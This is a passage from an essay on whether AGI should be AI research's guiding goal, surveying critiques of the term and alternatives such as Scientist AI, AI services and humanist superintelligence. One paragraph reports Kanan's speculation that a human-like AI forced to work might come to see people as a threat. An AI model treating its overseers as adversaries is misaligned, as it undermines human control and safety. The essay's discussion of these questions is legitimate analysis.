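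OpenAI has also given AGI less prominence in its public statements. The charter uses the term 12 times, while *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published the day before the new agreement, uses it only twice. The mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but Altman defends buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" by appealing to universal prosperity. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and had eventually removed all references to safety, although it still uses such language online. Word counts and tax forms are weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers do each day, but they suggest that the business has influenced the mission at least as much as the reverse.

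### The case against a north star

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, who had argued in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI express values, later joined 13 other researchers in a broader attack. In Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, they describe six traps that make it harder to choose good research goals. They think talk of AGI makes each one worse:

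- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume they agree. Journalists, for example, repeat claims about AGI as though everybody knew what the term meant.
- Supercharging bad science: vague ideas make weak experiments harder to challenge. One group of researchers credited a model with "imagination" because it could connect particular objects with a wider visual context.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a choice about what matters as purely technical. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence is an example.
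- Goal lottery: researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives and not because it has merit. Many chase the top score on a benchmark, which brings money and prestige even if the score says little about real use.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. If they advertise it for any environment, nobody can test it under normal operating conditions.
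- Normalised exclusion: the people and disciplines that AI affects have little say in its goals. Reporters often accept that a machine can replace experts in some field without asking the experts.

The trap of bad science recalls McDermott's complaint about procedures named UNDERSTAND. Generality debt is a less familiar trap. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including doing many kinds of task, coping with unfamiliar data, and being trainable for any task. A system can be general in one sense but not the others, so a researcher who promises "more general" AI hasn't yet said what would count as success.

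They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and let more people help choose the goals, including users, experts in other fields and the workers who label training data. A medical researcher might, for example, replace "general medical AI" with the aim of halving missed fractures in clinics that have no radiologist. After two years, anyone could check whether it had worked. Pursuing many goals and methods could mean distributing computing power more evenly instead of using most of it for AGI.

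Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider a rival proposal to keep AGI as the goal but define it better. They acknowledge that "Levels of AGI" brings disagreements about goals and risks into the open, and that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they give three reasons for dropping AGI as the goal anyway. People usually adopt it because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The term also has so much cultural significance that even careful researchers will encourage hype. And if the field needs a single goal, they think it should be to support and benefit human beings.

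The first reason is only partly convincing. The profile that Hendrycks and colleagues published later in 2025 contains ten separate scores, and a laboratory could work on long-term memory without expecting everybody else to do the same. The objection is to one dominant goal, so it would also apply to curing cancer if that goal took up most of the field's computers. The point about hype is stronger. Several careful definitions were available in September 2026, but Brockman and Huang could still make headlines without using any of them.

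The weakest part is the proposed substitute, "benefiting human beings", which is even vaguer than AGI, and people disagree at least as much about what it requires. OpenAI already combines the two by promising AGI that benefits all of humanity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that researchers have established ways of finding out whether a technology meets the needs of patients or consumers. But those methods work for a particular product and group of people, so the reply is another argument for specific goals.

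### Is AGI the cause of the traps?

A vague goal can help people cooperate because they don't have to settle their differences first. Ben Goertzel told Musser that after AI's reputation collapsed, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". The AGI label gave the few who still wanted to build them a shared name and a conference. Vagueness becomes a problem when people have to decide what they owe each other. OpenAI and Microsoft could start working together without an exact definition of AGI, but they then had to keep renegotiating it. OpenAI's promise to help another project has a similar weakness, since two competitors could argue indefinitely about which of them was close to AGI.

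Whether the goal attracts money is less clear. By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports on Microsoft planning documents from that time, which came out in the same lawsuit. An investor could hope for a $92 billion return without believing in AGI, as long as it believed customers would pay for AI. The goal may have made the forecast more plausible or helped OpenAI hire good researchers, but nobody can test whether Microsoft would have invested without it.

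Commerce and academic competition can evidently produce most of the traps without the goal of AGI. Companies invested heavily in expert systems in the 1980s, before anyone used the term AGI, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves cite that boom, along with the long neglect of neural networks, as part of the goal lottery. The machine-learning papers that Birhane, Kalluri and their colleagues studied show some of the same faults, though few of the papers' writers were working towards AGI.

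In the 2000s, by contrast, the small AGI community had the goal but little money. Its members still disagreed about what AGI meant and what kind of generality they wanted, but they were not racing for computing power and got little publicity. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the term itself causes confusion about aims, while exaggerated claims and concentrated resources depend more on money. This is consistent with the paper, which says only that AGI aggravates existing problems.

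Most respondents to the AAAI survey didn't put AGI first, so the people most likely to follow the paper's advice have the least to change. Conference organisers and reviewers could insist on precise claims, but they can't control how a company uses its own computers.

### Other goals

Several researchers and companies have proposed more definite targets to replace this one. These targets differ in which work would be funded and how success would be judged.

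| Goal | What it would fund | How to judge success |
|---|---|---|
| Many specific goals | Separate projects, chosen with the people who will use them | Whether each project meets its own target |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Systems that learn to specialise | Results better than the best people's, and the time it takes to learn a new task |
| Humanist superintelligence | Powerful systems for fields such as medicine, with limits on independence | Results in the field, with people still in control |
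| Scientist AI | Models that explain and predict but don't act | Accurate predictions and honest uncertainty |
| AI services | Many bounded services, including some that build new ones | Quality, cost and safety of each service |
| Economic automation | AI agents and software tools for paid work | The share of work they do acceptably |
| Human-like cognition | Continual learning, robots and internal simulation | Whether a system keeps learning from its own experience |

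In 2026, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and his co-authors proposed a goal called superhuman adaptable intelligence. They doubt that human intelligence is general, since people are good mainly at what they evolved or trained to do. They would rather have systems that can learn to beat people at any important task and do useful things that people can't. This goal doesn't treat human ability as a limit. But such a system would also count as AGI by most definitions, and somebody still has to decide which tasks are important. The main difference from AGI is that researchers would first build excellent specialists instead of one system that is fairly good at everything.

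Mustafa Suleyman announced humanist superintelligence as Microsoft's goal in November 2025, soon after the new contract had freed the company to pursue AGI itself. He wanted very capable systems that work within set limits on particular human problems, such as diagnosing disease and developing clean energy. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is the kind of product the company would fund under this goal. Its accuracy is easy to score on cases with a known diagnosis, but human control is harder to assess, because a doctor with formal authority over the system may approve every recommendation without checking it. Microsoft also sells general-purpose assistants, so the goal excludes little of the work it would otherwise do.

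Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would change more. He and his colleagues proposed it in 2025 because they think the main danger comes from giving a very capable system goals of its own. One part of a Scientist AI would generate theories to explain observations. The other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. It could help people design experiments, or check other systems' proposed actions and block any that are too likely to cause harm.

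Researchers could check the system's ordinary forecasts by seeing whether events it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten, but they would have few ways to check its estimates for disasters that have never happened. Customers want machines that get things done, so companies will probably keep building agents whether or not Bengio succeeds. The companies could still find his guard useful.

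Eric Drexler made a different case against a single powerful agent in 2019. He expected advanced AI to develop as a collection of services, each with a limited task and budget, and argued that together they could do everything people wanted from one general mind. Someone planning a hospital might use one service for the design, another to estimate the costs and a third to look for safety problems. The services wouldn't need any purpose beyond those jobs. The main objection is that clients may find it easier to hand the whole project to one agent, and that closely connected services might behave like a single agent anyway.

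Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), writing from inside Google, take a view close to Drexler's in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*. They suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of AI agents that can do more together than any one model. Because they expect agents rather than the passive services Drexler describes, they stress the need to learn how to organise and govern them.

Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, would give AGI's two meanings separate names. In a statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), he argues that AGI meant human-like generality in the 2000s, including the ability to learn new tasks and adapt to new situations, but that by the 2020s it meant doing most valuable work. He predicts that separate categories for economic automation and human-like cognition will replace the term.

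Kanan compares the first path to the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which answers questions and operates equipment but has no goals of its own. The danger is that too few people will control it. A human-like system would learn continually, simulate outcomes internally and probably need some kind of body. It would also pursue its own goals, and Kanan worries that if people forced it to work, it might come to see them as a threat. He expects the first human-like systems by the mid-2030s and doesn't think they will be language models.

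The split is useful because it gives funders and regulators two sets of risks to consider instead of one. Kanan is less convincing about the limits of current systems. He wrote that their creativity amounts to mixing old ideas in new ways, but a few months later a language model found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. His second category is also not quite human-likeness in Ying and colleagues' sense, since a machine could learn throughout its life without making human mistakes. Still, it is the only goal in the table that gives researchers much reason to study how people think.

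### Paying for more than one future

The most detailed argument for spreading research funding more widely comes from the Computing Community Consortium, a committee of the Computing Research Association in the United States. For *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), a task force held discussions with AI experts and described six approaches that might follow today's neural networks. Each approach had to be possible, though not necessarily likely, and had to address a specific technical issue. Each description also had to include a goal and a means of reaching it. Most definitions of AGI would fail that last requirement, because they describe what a machine should be able to do but not how to build it.

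Two of the six approaches borrow from living things. Neuromorphic researchers make chips modelled on nerve tissue, mainly to save power and space, and embodied AI researchers want machines to learn by acting in the physical world. Neuro-symbolic researchers combine neural networks with logic, multi-agent researchers divide work among specialised programs, and quantum researchers hope to use quantum mechanics to speed up certain searches. The sixth approach, human-centred AI, aims to augment human abilities. It would need machines that can follow social cues and work out what their human partners are thinking.

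Jensen and colleagues blame competition rather than AGI for the narrowness of current research. Companies are building on the same published results and have little to protect them from one another, so they concentrate on extending what already works. Today's methods came from decades of mostly government-funded academic research, done when nobody could tell that neural networks would win. The task force concludes that governments should again fund varied approaches, partly through long-lived research institutes. University researchers have a stake in this conclusion because they would receive much of the money, but the history supports it.

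Some of their criticism of language models has dated quickly. In July 2025 they described the models as less effective at multi-step reasoning and at handling complex environments, and GPT-6 Astra has since nearly finished ARC-AGI-3. Companies have also taken up multi-agent systems without waiting for public institutes. But the case for variety depends on how the chance of success changes with funding, not on whether current methods fail.

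Suppose each of the six approaches would have an independent 10 per cent chance of a major breakthrough if it received a sixth of the budget. The chance of at least one breakthrough would then be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. Spending the whole budget on one approach would have to raise its chance from 10 to 47 per cent to do as well. But some research needs a large minimum investment. If a sixth of the budget gave each approach only a 1 per cent chance, spreading the money would give about a 6 per cent chance of any breakthrough, and concentrating it could easily be better.

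Training the largest language models is probably like the second case, which helps explain why companies concentrate their spending. Testing a new kind of chip or a way for robots to keep learning, as a university group might, is more like the first. Funders who can't tell which case they face could pay for small trials of all six, then give more to the ones that improve.
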